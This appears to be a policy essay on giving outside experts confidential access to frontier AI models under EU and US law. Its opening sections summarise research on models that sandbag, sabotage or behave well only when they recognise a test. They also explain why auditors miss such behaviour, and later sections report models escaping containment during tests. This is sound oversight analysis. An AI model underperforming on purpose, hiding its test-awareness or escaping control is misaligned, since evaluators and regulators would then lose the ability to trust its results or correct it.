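Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder to find, because a model that fails a test on purpose can look just like one that lacks the ability. Taylor, Black and colleagues, most of them at Britain's AI Security Institute, tested this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). They gave a team of examiners five models, two of which were sandbagging on certain tests. The examiners spent 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and apply white-box probes for deception. They classified only one model correctly, which is worse than random guessing would do on average. They identified one of the sandbagging models, missed the other and wrongly concluded that the remaining three were sandbagging too.

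The probes signaled deception on one sandbagging model across many tests, and were much more effective than the black-box methods. But they also gave false alarms, and the examiners found it hard to know when to trust them. The examiners then had another 80 person-hours in which they could train the models, and they judged two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct example of the test task restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It also sometimes improved honest models, so it worked poorly as a detector.

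This supports the argument for fine-tuning access more strongly than the score of two out of five suggests. To find out how dangerous a model could be, an adviser may only need to train it briefly on the task and test it again, without knowing whether it was deliberately underperforming. This is close to what Taylor and colleagues recommend for now, though they warn that their models may have been easier to restore to full performance than models that start underperforming on their own.

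Simply asking the model is not a good substitute. In *Did you lie?* (2026), researchers asked ordinary models that had not been trained to underperform 11 yes-or-no questions about deliberate underperformance. Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed on three and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B on six, while three other models answered all 11 correctly.

White-box lie detectors have a modest advantage at best. Goyal and colleagues cite a comparison in which detectors that read activations only weakly outperformed black-box ones. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) found no advantage on a related task, in which AI agents read a transcript of some unexpected behaviour and predicted whether a given change to the prompt would alter it. Agents that could also use one of three activation-reading tools, including a natural language autoencoder, predicted no better than agents with the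 transcript alone. The tools' outputs usually described both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never described one as causing the other. A black-box examiner could get the right answer by changing the prompt and running the model again. The behaviours were mostly simple mistakes, and the tools may do better on models that are concealing something, as they did in the auditing game.

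Examiners can learn a lot from transcripts of a model's behaviour when the model does not try to conceal it. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's internal work and mixed them with two benign ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts of test conversations. A human researcher working from these results identified all five models within two hours.

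An outsider would have found this harder. The human auditor worked at Anthropic, and the saboteurs mostly behaved normally on tasks unrelated to the company, so an examiner who didn't know what its internal work looked like could have tested the wrong things. The automated auditor's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The evidence against the other two was in individual transcripts and was lost when the auditor averaged over thousands of them. Panels and regulators often receive only a summary, and an adviser in that position would have cleared those two saboteurs.

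### What 3,000 clean answers show

Suppose an adviser sends a model 3,000 test prompts and finds no dangerous answer. If the model fails with probability *p* on each test, and the tests are independent, the chance of *n* clean answers in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. With 3,000 tests, the bound is 0.1%. If the true failure rate were higher, the adviser would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures.

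Even if every assumption holds, this bound may not be very reassuring, because a model that failed in 0.1% of ten million conversations a day would fail 10,000 times a day. To bring the bound down to one in a million, the adviser would need three million clean answers. The warning by Casper and colleagues about finite queries applies here, because the tests can support a statement about a rate, given certain assumptions, but never a guarantee.

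One of those assumptions is that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. Suppose it recognises a share *s* of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other *n*(1 − *s*) tests then give information about how it behaves in use, and the bound becomes 3/(*n*(1 − *s*)). If the model recognises 26% of the 3,000 tests, 2,220 remain and the bound rises only slightly, to 0.14%. If it recognises 99%, 30 remain and the bound is about 10%. If it recognises all of them, there is no bound, the model could fail every time in real use, and more queries of the same kind would not help. The adviser would see 3,000 clean answers in all three cases.

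Models sometimes write that they suspect they are being tested, and a black-box examiner can look for such remarks. But a model can also represent the suspicion internally without mentioning it. Anthropic used its autoencoders to look for this unspoken suspicion in Claude Opus 4.6. The company found signs of it in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions while coding and on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations on Claude.ai.

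These figures are not direct measurements of *s*, because a model may suspect a test and behave no differently. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, took descriptions of the activations at 50 random points in each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if a grading model found a reference to testing in any of them. The descriptions often contain invented details, which are another source of error. Nobody can observe what the model actually believes, so the researchers checked whether the measure moved in the right direction. It was higher on tests than in real use, and it fell when they rewrote the tests to be more realistic. Two of 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude for coding also counted as aware, but both were conversations about designing evaluations.

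An outside examiner could use a tool like this to find the tests that a model appears to recognise, discard or rewrite them, and calculate the bound from the rest. With permission to alter activations, the examiner could also suppress those linked to recognising a test and run the same tests again. Any failures that then appeared would show that the clean record was misleading. The examiner would need the developer's cooperation for all of this, because training an autoencoder takes further copies of the model and a lot of computing power, and running it on long transcripts is expensive.

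Records of real use could help even without access to activations. If an adviser drew 3,000 conversations at random from a developer's logs and found no failures, the 0.1% bound would apply to the model's behaviour with real users over the period the logs covered. The adviser would need to recognise a failure on reading it, and the developer would have to protect users' privacy and prove that the logs were complete. The adviser also could not use logs to assess a model that the developer had not yet put into use.

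## The European Union's scientific panel and its evaluation experts

In the European Union, outside experts can in principle see confidential information about AI models whether or not the developer agrees. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, demand documents from developers of general-purpose AI models and examine the models themselves. The Commission's AI Office does most of this work. Outside experts who sit on a scientific panel may ask for documents they need to advise the Office. The Commission may also appoint experts, from the panel or elsewhere, to evaluate a model on its behalf.

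The European Commission announced the appointment of the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They serve for two years, and most work in universities, according to the Commission's page about the panel. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh is the chair and Nicolas Moës is the vice-chair. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, is also a member. His membership could give him access to company documents that he does not get as the report's chair.

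Under Article 68 of the Act, the panel helps develop ways of testing models, advises on which models pose a "systemic risk", and alerts the AI Office when it suspects one. A systemic risk is one that comes from the most capable models and could spread widely enough to harm public health, safety or society across the EU.

### Asking for documents

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the "panel regulation", sets out the procedure for requesting documents. If, for example, some panel members want to advise on whether a developer's monitors cover the AI agents that work inside the company, the Commission consults the chair and then appoints a rapporteur to lead the task and two contributors to help. Only the rapporteur may request the developer's documents, and only after a third of the panel (20 of 60 members) has authorised the request.

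The request must show that the rapporteur could not do the task without the documents, and that it is limited to what the task needs in amount, scope, detail and type. The second condition is hard for an outsider to meet because, while a rapporteur can easily name a test report mentioned in a system card, it is hard to specify a monitoring log that nobody outside the company has heard of.

A hearing is one partial remedy. If three members ask for one, the chair may have the panel's secretariat organise it, and the developer's staff could then explain what records exist. But the secretariat must publish the conclusions, so a developer would probably say little that wasn't already public.

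Once a request from the panel is complete, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether it is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. The Office can ask for more information at any time before it decides. If it refuses, it must give the panel its reasons. If it agrees, it may prepare a decision for the Commission, which then demands the documents from the developer. The regulation sets no deadline for this demand, so the panel could wait much longer than two weeks for the documents.

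Once the documents arrive, only the rapporteur and the contributors may read them, through a secure system that the Office provides and for a limited time, which they can ask to extend. Before getting access, the rapporteur must declare that they will use the information only for the stated purpose and describe how they will keep it safe. The Office can still refuse access if it has grounds to expect a leak or a security problem.

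Neither the Act nor the regulation specifies how heavily a trade secret should count against a request. One possible model comes from German competition law, where the Federal Supreme Court held in 2024 that disclosing trade secrets in an investigation must be "suitable, necessary, and appropriate" (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). If the AI Office reasoned the same way, a request for one week of monitoring records would be much more likely to succeed than a request for all of them.

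The AI Office has a lot of power at every stage. It runs the secretariat with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. It also judges the request, holds the documents and can refuse access at the end. This has advantages, since one body is responsible for preventing leaks and the developer deals with only one authority. But if panel members thought the Office had been too lenient with a developer, they would have to ask the Office itself for the evidence, and the regulation gives them no appeal. The main check is that the Office must report regularly on requests and decisions to the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states.

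### Examining the model

Experts who evaluate a model for the Commission can get much deeper access. Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate a model, but must consult the Board first. The evaluation may check whether the developer complies with the Act, if documents have not settled this, or investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the panel. Before requesting access, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about internal tests and safeguards, which could help it decide what to ask for.

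*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the "evaluation regulation", took effect on 10 August 2026. It lets the European Commission demand access to a model through an API, and to its source code, its weights and the infrastructure that hosts it. The Commission can also ask to inspect and change the system's state while the model runs. Its access may include everything available to the developer's employees, and more.

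On paper this goes beyond AL3, the highest access level Charnock and colleagues proposed. The regulation also covers practical obstacles that can ruin an evaluation. The Commission may specify how fast the model must respond and how many queries it must handle, so its decision could require enough speed for an evaluator who needs three million answers. The developer must not impose technical limits that would seriously impede the evaluation.

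The Commission cannot demand all of this every time, because the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. Each decision must specify the access and the time limit. An evaluator measuring how often a model gives dangerous answers might need only a fast API and a version without filters. A suspected backdoor would be a better reason to ask for the weights.

"Employee-level" access also means something narrower here than the access Anthropic voluntarily gave METR. The regulation defines access to a model, whereas METR's access also covered documents and staff. A system for monitoring agents, like the one in which METR found a flaw, may not count as infrastructure for hosting the model. To examine such a system, the Commission might have to combine an evaluation with a demand for documents.

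Under an unusual rule, the Commission may require the developer to disable any logging that could record the Commission's access, to the extent necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A developer that could read the test prompts might train its model on them or work out what the Commission suspected. But companies also use access logs to detect theft. If an evaluator had access to the weights and nobody kept a record, the developer might never learn that someone had copied them. One solution would be for the Commission to keep its own log, sealed unless theft was suspected. The regulation neither requires nor prevents this.

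The Commission can find evaluators by publishing a call for experts, drawing on a standing list, hiring a contractor through public procurement or appointing panel members directly. If it picks a panel member, it must check whether the evaluation could affect that person's independence in a task they already have on the panel. If so, another member takes over the task. This prevents people from advising on their own work, but it may also exclude the member who knows the model best from the panel's advice about it.

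A developer may object to an evaluator by submitting "reasoned observations" that the person lacks the expertise, independence or diligence the Act requires. This is much weaker than a veto, because the Commission may end an appointment over a developer's objection only if the objection proves the point "manifestly and unequivocally", and the regulation does not oblige the Commission to pause the evaluation in the meantime. A lower standard of proof would have let developers delay an evaluation by challenging one expert after another.

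### Duties of secrecy and independence

| | Panel member | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and contracts with developers | None during the term that could affect independence | Commission considers contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months |
| Other ties | Public declaration covering, among other things, the past five years' work and research funding, investments above €10,000 and close family | A declaration of interest; Commission also considers shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and earlier evaluations for the Commission |
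| Secrecy | Signed declaration of confidentiality, Article 339, Article 78, rules on classified information | Commitment to confidentiality, Article 339, Article 78, suitable security protocols |
| Sanction named | Dismissal, among "all appropriate measures" | End of the appointment |

Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids people who serve EU institutions from disclosing professional secrets, especially information about companies, even after they leave. Article 78 of the AI Act protects source code and trade secrets in particular. It also requires authorities to request only strictly necessary data and to delete it when they no longer need it, and the evaluation regulation extends both duties to evaluators. Deletion reduces the damage from a later break-in, but it also makes an expert's conclusions harder to recheck. The Commission's rules on classified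 information also apply to panel members, but a company's trade secrets are not classified merely because they are valuable.

The panel regulation bars panel members from having a job or contract with a developer that "could affect" their independence. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) is stricter and rules out any job or contract with a developer from the time of application until the end of the term. Older ties do not automatically disqualify a candidate, but the Commission can reject the candidate because of them, or appoint the candidate and exclude them from particular meetings, drafting work or votes.

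This line is difficult to draw because many people with experience judging confidential evidence got it by working with developers. One panel member, Marius Hobbhahn, is a founder of Apollo Research, which has tested unreleased models. An expert may have no contract with a developer while their employer has one. The declaration form partly covers this problem by asking about support for the candidate's research organisation. Banning everyone whose employer had ever worked with a developer would make the panel more independent, but the panel would know much less about how such evaluations go wrong.

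Neither regulation makes experts wait before they join a developer, which is surprising given how much developers fear losing secrets this way. The evaluation regulation is stricter with the outside lawyers and technical experts that a developer can hire when it faces a possible fine. They can read the full documents in the Commission's file, including those that other companies supplied, and must tell the Commission if they go to work for that developer or a competitor within three years of the end of the investigation. Panel members and evaluators have no equivalent duty, although they must still keep the secrets.

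Dismissal is the harshest penalty for experts that these texts mention, though "all appropriate measures" could include others, such as a claim for damages. Most members would lose little money if dismissed, since the Commission pays them only when they serve as rapporteur or contributor on a task that the AI Office requested. The stronger deterrents are outside the Act. A 2016 EU directive on trade secrets requires member states to let companies sue people who disclose secrets in breach of a duty of confidentiality, and an expert who leaked information would find it hard to get confidential access again. By contrast, a developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its yearly sales.

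Article 78 contains an exception for cases covered by Article 5 of the trade secrets directive, which include revealing wrongdoing to protect the public interest. An expert who found evidence of a crime in a developer's files could try to rely on this exception to publish it, but the legal risk would be serious because the panel regulation and Article 339 impose separate duties of confidentiality and do not repeat the exception. Telling the AI Office would be much safer, and the Act leaves the Commission and the member states free to issue warnings.

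Experts also have little control over what the public learns from their work. The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, except where this would reveal trade secrets, other confidential business information or "strategic interests of the Union". Evaluators get no right to publish. Neither regulation gives experts the right, which METR has used, to tell readers whether the missing passages matter. In formal proceedings, the Commission can release information that a company wants to keep secret if there is an overriding interest in doing so, but the expert who found the information has no say in the decision. If the company objects within a week, the Commission must issue a reasoned decision and wait at least another week before releasing the information.

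### Thirty-one votes and three readers

The panel's main power is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office about a model. Under Article 90, the panel may send one if it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk. The panel regulation requires a majority of all members, 31 out of 60, to approve an alert.

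Suppose a rapporteur and two contributors have read a developer's incident reports and recommend an alert. Even if all three vote for it, at least 28 of the 31 votes needed must come from members who have not seen the reports. The three cannot share the reports with the other members, because only they have access and the duty of confidentiality has no exception for colleagues on the panel.

The other members can still learn something from the recommendation. Say that, from public evidence, they put the chance that the model poses the suspected risk at 20%. Say also that the readers would recommend an alert in 90% of cases where the risk was real, and in 15% of cases where it was not. The chance that the risk is real, given the recommendation, is then

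(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15) = 0.6

A 60% chance is surely a reason to suspect something. On these figures, a member who had not read the file could reasonably vote for the alert.

The three readers were not independent. They read the same file and worked on it together, so a misleading document could mislead all three. If they had been independent and each had the same reliability, three matching recommendations would raise the chance to about 98%.

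The 90% and 15% figures are the weak point in the calculation. The other members can guess at them from the readers' reputations, but can't check them against the file. Their guesses would be better if the readers described their work without revealing what the documents said, for example how many incident reports they had read, whether any were missing and whether the three of them had disagreed. The duty of confidentiality probably allows this, though a cautious lawyer might advise against it.

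An alert must also give reasons and describe the relevant facts. The AI Office already holds the documents, so the readers could refer to them by number and leave out the contents. The majority would then approve a text without being able to check its most important claims. The panel regulation requires the panel to adopt rules for a "silence procedure", in which a proposal passes unless members object by a deadline. If the panel used this for alerts, some of the 31 votes might come from members who had not considered even the public evidence.

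So the majority can judge whether there is enough to justify a closer look, but not whether the readers have understood the file correctly. That is mostly good enough for an alert, because Recital 163, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes alerts as triggering follow-ups such as investigations. If an alert is wrong, the Office can close it, and the panel can correct or withdraw it.

A reassuring opinion is more dangerous. If the three members who read the evidence concluded that a developer's safeguards were adequate, and the panel adopted that conclusion as its opinion, the judgement would appear to have the backing of 60 experts, though only three could defend it. The opinion would be more honest if it stated how many members had read the evidence.

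The panel can avoid some of these problems by sending an alert before anyone reads a secret file. An alert may be based on information that members gathered themselves, and the public reports of the Hugging Face break-in might have given them reason to suspect a risk. The AI Office could then use its own powers to get the documents or evaluate the model. The office has two weeks to decide what to do with an alert. If it takes action, the secretariat appoints a rapporteur and two contributors to advise on it, so three panel members are again closely involved. Otherwise, the office closes the alert, and the regulation does not require it to explain why.

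### The first six months

The accounts of the panel that the Commission had published by 25 November 2026 mention no rapporteur's request for documents, no qualified alert and no evaluation of a model by outside experts. Any of these could have happened without being reported, because the panel regulation does not expressly require the secretariat to publish alerts or requests.

The panel has had some influence, however. On 9 October it held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, about models that had escaped their developers' control. On the same day, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026), Virkkunen declared the EU's existing rules adequate for rogue agents. The panel then contributed questions to the information requests that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic, according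 to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessments and security as a result.

These questions are useful because the panel would learn much more from an answer covering every breach than from the incidents the companies chose to publicise. But helping to write the questions does not give members a right to read the answers. The access procedure in the panel regulation covers documents that the Commission demands after a request from a rapporteur. If the Office sent its questions on its own initiative, as the Commission's account suggests, the procedure does not clearly apply to the replies. The Office may have other ways to share them, since every member has signed a declaration of confidentiality.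 The Commission has not said whether the Office has shared them.

When the panel first met in person, on 23 November, it was still deciding the scope of its initial projects, including those on evaluations, cyber risk and loss of control. Staffing may also slow the work. Just before the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the AI Office's evaluation unit at 36 people. A unit of that size would need outside experts for any large evaluation, but it would also need staff to select them, check their security and draft the access decisions.

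On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), these could open in December or slip to January. They concern OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and the three organisations that Anthropic's Claude attacked after reaching the internet during tests. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies.

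Under the evaluation regulation, the Commission may demand documents and bring in experts to evaluate models before it opens formal proceedings. In urgent cases, it may also temporarily keep a model off the market if there is a risk of serious damage and it has found a prima facie breach of the Act. The Commission could therefore appoint an evaluator now if the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic are incomplete.

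### Whether the Act covers internal testing

Both companies may have a strong defence. Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service, and the break-ins happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported the Commission's inquiries in October. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes how lawyers then disputed whether the Act covered such testing at all.

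Under the same article, the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that a test became a real-world test when the model broke into another company's systems. The companies could answer that they had set up a closed test and that its failure did not make it a real-world test. The companies' argument seems stronger, because the Act defines real-world testing as something a developer sets out to do.

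The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as its sale or use. Bloomberg's sources suggested a case along these lines, in which the incidents would count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the exclusion covered everything before release, the word "development" in Article 55 would apply to little. However, a court could reconcile the two by holding that the duty begins only once a model is on the market, and then covers risks that arose while the developer was building it.

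Whether the exclusion applies therefore depends largely on facts that the companies hold. It covers only activity before release, so it is harder to invoke if the escaped model was already on the market in some form, and the defence is much stronger if the model was new and nobody outside the company had used it. OpenAI's break-in happened in July, before the Commission could impose fines, so a case might have to focus on failures that continued after 2 August.

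The answer will also determine how useful the two routes are to outside experts. If the exclusion covers all testing before release, the Commission may be unable to demand a model's weights or test records until the developer puts the model on the market. By then the developer may have been using it internally for months.

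## American advisers as special government employees

The U.S. government usually lets an outside expert see a company's secrets by hiring them part-time. The U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* defines a special government employee (SGE) as an officer or employee appointed to temporary duties, with or without pay, for no more than 130 days in any 365-day period. Someone working five days a week would reach that limit in six months. SGEs face lighter ethics rules than permanent staff and can usually keep their main jobs, such as a university professorship.

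The limit would rarely hinder a review of a frontier model. METR's three-week test of Anthropic's monitoring would have used about 15 days. But an expert who spent a year working full-time at a developer would need a different kind of appointment.

Agencies also take advice from representatives and contractors. A representative speaks for a group, such as an industry or consumers, and is not normally a government employee. A contractor provides a service, often through a company or university. An SGE, a representative and a contractor could all read the same document but would face different penalties for leaking it.

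### Penalties for leaks

The Trade Secrets Act, section 1905 of Title 18, makes it a crime for federal officers and employees to disclose certain company information they learn through their work, unless the law authorizes it. The act makes no exception for part-time employees. It covers trade secrets, processes, operations and "style of work", among other things. That is broad enough to include how a developer staffs its monitoring team, even if no court would call that a trade secret. Offenders can be fined and imprisoned for up to a year, and they must be removed from their jobs.

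The act also names a few people outside the government's permanent staff, such as company employees assigned to an agency under an exchange programme, but it does not name contractors or representatives in general. According to the Department of Justice's *Protection Of Government Property*, an archived guide for prosecutors, the government must prove that the defendant was an officer or employee of the United States.

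Prosecutions are rare. TRAC, which compiles federal enforcement data, listed two under this section of the U.S. Code for fiscal year 2026, as of August. The Supreme Court held in Chrysler Corp. v. Brown (1979) that private parties cannot sue under the act itself, so a developer must rely on the government to prosecute one of the government's own advisers.

Contractors and representatives still face legal risks if they disclose confidential information. A developer may be able to sue them for misusing a trade secret, and a contractor may also have broken a contract. A separate federal law, which applies to everyone, punishes theft of trade secrets with up to ten years in prison, but only if the person intended to benefit someone other than the owner economically. A contractor who sold test results to a rival would therefore risk a much longer sentence than an SGE who gave them to a journalist.

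### Who may serve

Section 208 of Title 18 often determines whether an expert can see the evidence. It bars federal employees, including SGEs, from taking part in a matter that could affect their own financial interests or those of certain others, such as a spouse or employer. An agency can waive the bar if the interest is too small to affect the person's work or, for members of advisory committees, if the need for their expertise outweighs the conflict. The agency can also exclude someone who merely appears biased, for example because of a close relationship with the company.

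Figures on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which takes advice on new drugs from committees of outside experts, give some idea of how often these rules exclude people. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, covers 17 of the FDA's drug committees between June 2018 and September 2024. The committees invited members 2,566 times, and members missed meetings because of possible conflicts 123 times, or about 5%. The FDA granted 51 financial waivers. The cancer drug committee accounted for 57 of those absences and 24 of the waivers.

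A committee on frontier AI would probably lose a larger proportion of its candidates, because many people who understand the models have ties to one of the few developers. An expert on chemistry with a small holding in a drug company might get a waiver. A waiver would be much harder to justify for a former OpenAI employee whose shares in the company made up most of their wealth, even if nobody else knew as much about the monitoring system under review.

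Agencies must generally publish financial waivers, so the public can see which conflicts they accepted. But the FDA relies on members to declare their own interests. GAO also found that, more than 13 years after Congress required guidance, the FDA still had not published how it decides whether a financial conflict should exclude someone.

### Open meetings with closed parts

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires federal advisory committees to meet in public and to make the documents they receive available, with exceptions for confidential material. An agency may close part of a meeting to discuss trade secrets or confidential commercial information. According to an FDA notice on GovInfo, the other grounds include personal privacy, law enforcement files and information whose early release would frustrate a planned government action.

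Under the FDA's own stricter rules, no meeting may be entirely closed. To close part of a meeting, the commissioner must decide in writing that this is necessary, get the chief lawyer's agreement, and announce the reasons. The closed part must be as short as possible, and forming the committee's advice is not in itself a reason to close it. According to the text on FindLaw, if the chair and the responsible official let in someone who is not entitled to attend, that part of the meeting becomes open to anyone, so letting in an interested company as a favour is risky.

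The Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart B—Meeting Procedures* allows members of FDA advisory committees to take notes and discuss the deliberations in public afterwards, but they must not reveal secret information, the numerical votes in a closed session or who expressed which view there. The FDA can also order members not to discuss a particular matter, for instance while it prepares a sensitive decision. Under the same rules, an adviser on a frontier model could explain a concern publicly in general terms, unless the agency ordered them not to.

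The open-meeting rule applies to committees, so an agency can avoid it by consulting experts in other ways. FDA regulations, for example, do not count two or more consultants who meet with the agency ad hoc as an advisory committee. An agency could appoint three special government employees, show them a developer's files and ask for their views without holding a public meeting. This would protect the developer's secrets well, but the public might never learn about any disagreement among the advisers.

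### What the public can request

Anyone may ask for federal records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). Its fourth exemption protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information that a company or other outsider has given the government. For decades, courts generally asked whether releasing such information would cause substantial competitive harm, at least when the government had required the company to submit it.

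The Supreme Court rejected that test in Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much money individual shops received from food stamps. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. It did not decide whether the promise is necessary.

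A developer that hands over unpublished test results under a written promise of secrecy would probably meet this standard if a court accepted that the results were commercial. The developer would not have to show that a rival could use the results, so those revealing an embarrassing safety failure could get the same protection as a valuable training method.

However, a 2016 amendment to FOIA allows an agency to withhold information only if it foresees that release would harm an interest that an exemption protects, or if another law forbids release. Courts have disagreed about how much the amendment requires for commercial information, partly because the Trade Secrets Act may itself forbid release.

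FOIA also has no general exemption for dangerous information. To withhold an explanation of how to get past a safety filter, the agency might have to classify it or argue that it was commercially confidential.

### Reporting a suspected crime

Since 2016, section 1833(b) of Title 18 has shielded people from liability under federal and state trade secret laws when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also protects people who include a trade secret in a court filing made under seal.

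This immunity probably helps an evaluator with an NDA more than an SGE, whose job already involves telling officials what the files contain. It does not cover telling a journalist or expressly protect anyone from a claim for breach of contract, though a court might refuse to enforce an NDA against someone who reported a crime.

The larger gap is that a model can be dangerous even if no one has broken the law. An evaluator who found that a model could help an amateur make a weapon would have no violation to report if the developer had met all its legal duties. But if the developer had published a materially false statement about that risk, the evaluator could suspect a breach of California's SB 53 and report it in confidence to the state's attorney general.

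### How drug committees see unpublished data

The FDA's drug committees show how these rules work together. Nearly all their voting members are SGEs. Before a meeting on a new drug, members receive briefing papers from the company and usually from FDA staff too. *Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008), the FDA's guidance for companies, says members will receive complete copies, including the passages the public will not see. The FDA tells members in writing which passages they must not discuss in open session. The Code of Federal Regulations also requires it to give them a summary of the secrecy laws that apply.

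Every member therefore has the same evidence, which avoids the problem that the EU's scientific panel would face if 31 members had to vote on documents that only three had read.

The guidance sets a timetable in business days before the meeting. The FDA tells the company about the meeting 55 days before. A company that wants to keep something secret must submit a full version and a redacted one at least 42 days before, and explain each redaction in detail. The FDA gives its view of the redactions 34 days before, discusses any disagreements, and makes a final decision 28 days before. The committee gets the full papers 21 to 14 days before, and the public gets the redacted version at least two days before.

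A company that disagrees can go to court, and the FDA will hold back the disputed material until the case is over and may also postpone the meeting. The agency still makes the first decision about what is secret, whereas under SB 53 the AI developer does.

The FDA usually publishes some kinds of information and redacts others. The right-hand column gives the nearest equivalent for a frontier model.

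| In the drug file | Usually public? | Nearest equivalent for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of safety and effectiveness data | Yes | Summaries of dangerous-capability tests |
| Trial protocols and statistical methods | Yes | Test conditions and scoring rules |
| Raw data on patients | No | Full transcripts |
| Manufacturing process | No | Training methods |

AI developers often leave test conditions out of their system cards, so a frontier model committee that followed the FDA's practice would improve the public record even if it released no raw data. The FDA's guidance lets a company keep such information secret by showing that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm, but it predates Argus Leader, in which the Supreme Court rejected that test for FOIA. However, the FDA also relies on its own regulations, which allow it to release data relevant to a committee's discussion.

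Members don't have to trust the company's summary, even if they never analyze the raw data themselves. Drug makers must submit detailed trial data with an application, and the FDA's scientists and statisticians can rerun the analysis. For example, if a company left out patients who had dropped out of a trial, the agency's reviewers could put them back in and tell the committee how the result changed. Members can then ask both sides why their figures differ. The committee's advice depends heavily on the FDA's analysis, because 11 experts who meet for a day could not do it themselves.

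The FDA is more wary of people who work for the industry. Industry representatives do not vote, and may see trade secrets only if the agency has also appointed them as SGEs, according to the rule on FindLaw. The list of people who may attend a session closed for trade secrets includes consumer representatives who are SGEs, but does not mention industry representatives. In April 2025 the FDA announced that it would limit committee membership for employees of companies it regulates, except where a law requires an industry representative or, in rare cases, where nobody else has the expertise.

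### Where the comparison with frontier models fails

Drug makers submit their data because they cannot sell a new drug without the FDA's approval. No federal law gives an agency the same power over frontier developers, although Congress is considering bills that would create a regulator. A developer can therefore stop answering questions from a committee of SGEs and still release its model.

This also gives the agency less power to insist on publication. The FDA can insist on releasing trial summaries because the company needs the meeting. An AI agency that did the same might get nothing the next time it asked for information, so it would be tempted to promise secrecy for the whole file. After Argus Leader, that promise would also make it much easier for the agency to refuse a FOIA request.

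A developer can commit a crime by giving false information to a federal agency, even if it provides the information voluntarily. But it is generally legal for the developer to leave information out if what it submits is true and no law requires the rest. A special government employee could check every test result in the file and still not know that the developer had left out the worst one. By contrast, the FDA can look for a missing drug trial because it normally receives the plans for human trials before they begin.

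The timing also differs. A drug company must send the FDA its laboratory and animal data before it first tests a new drug on people. A committee on frontier AI that met just before a model's release would be too late to advise on the risks of using the model inside the company.

The FDA's reviewers also have established methods and a product that stays the same. After a trial, everyone can agree on how many patients died. Test results for a model are less settled, and the developer may update the model a month later. A legal duty to submit data would at least let the agency's staff repeat the tests on the same version and look for missing results, but even then a committee would not have the equivalent of a drug trial.

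Finally, a leaked method for getting a model to design a pathogen could hurt anyone, whereas leaked trial data mostly hurts the company. A maximum of a year in prison may be enough to deter leaks of trial data. An agency might want stronger protection for the part of a file that describes such a method, including classification, which would limit access to advisers with a security clearance.

### One file and three readers

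Suppose a developer gives a federal agency a 100-page file on an unreleased model. Ten pages summarise how much the model helped novices plan a biological attack, 20 describe how the developer ran the test, 50 contain transcripts, and the last 20 give the settings of a safety filter. The file is not classified, and the agency has adopted the FDA's committee rules. The agency wants advice from an SGE, a contractor who specialises in biological tests, and an industry representative who works for a rival developer and is not an SGE.

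| | SGE | Industry representative | Contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| May read the full file? | Yes, unless a conflict of interest excludes them | No, only the public version | Yes, if the agency's rules and the contract allow it |
| Prosecution under the Trade Secrets Act for a leak? | Yes, up to a year in prison | No | Probably not |
| Other consequences | Loss of the post | Loss of the seat, possible lawsuit | Loss of the contract, possible lawsuit |

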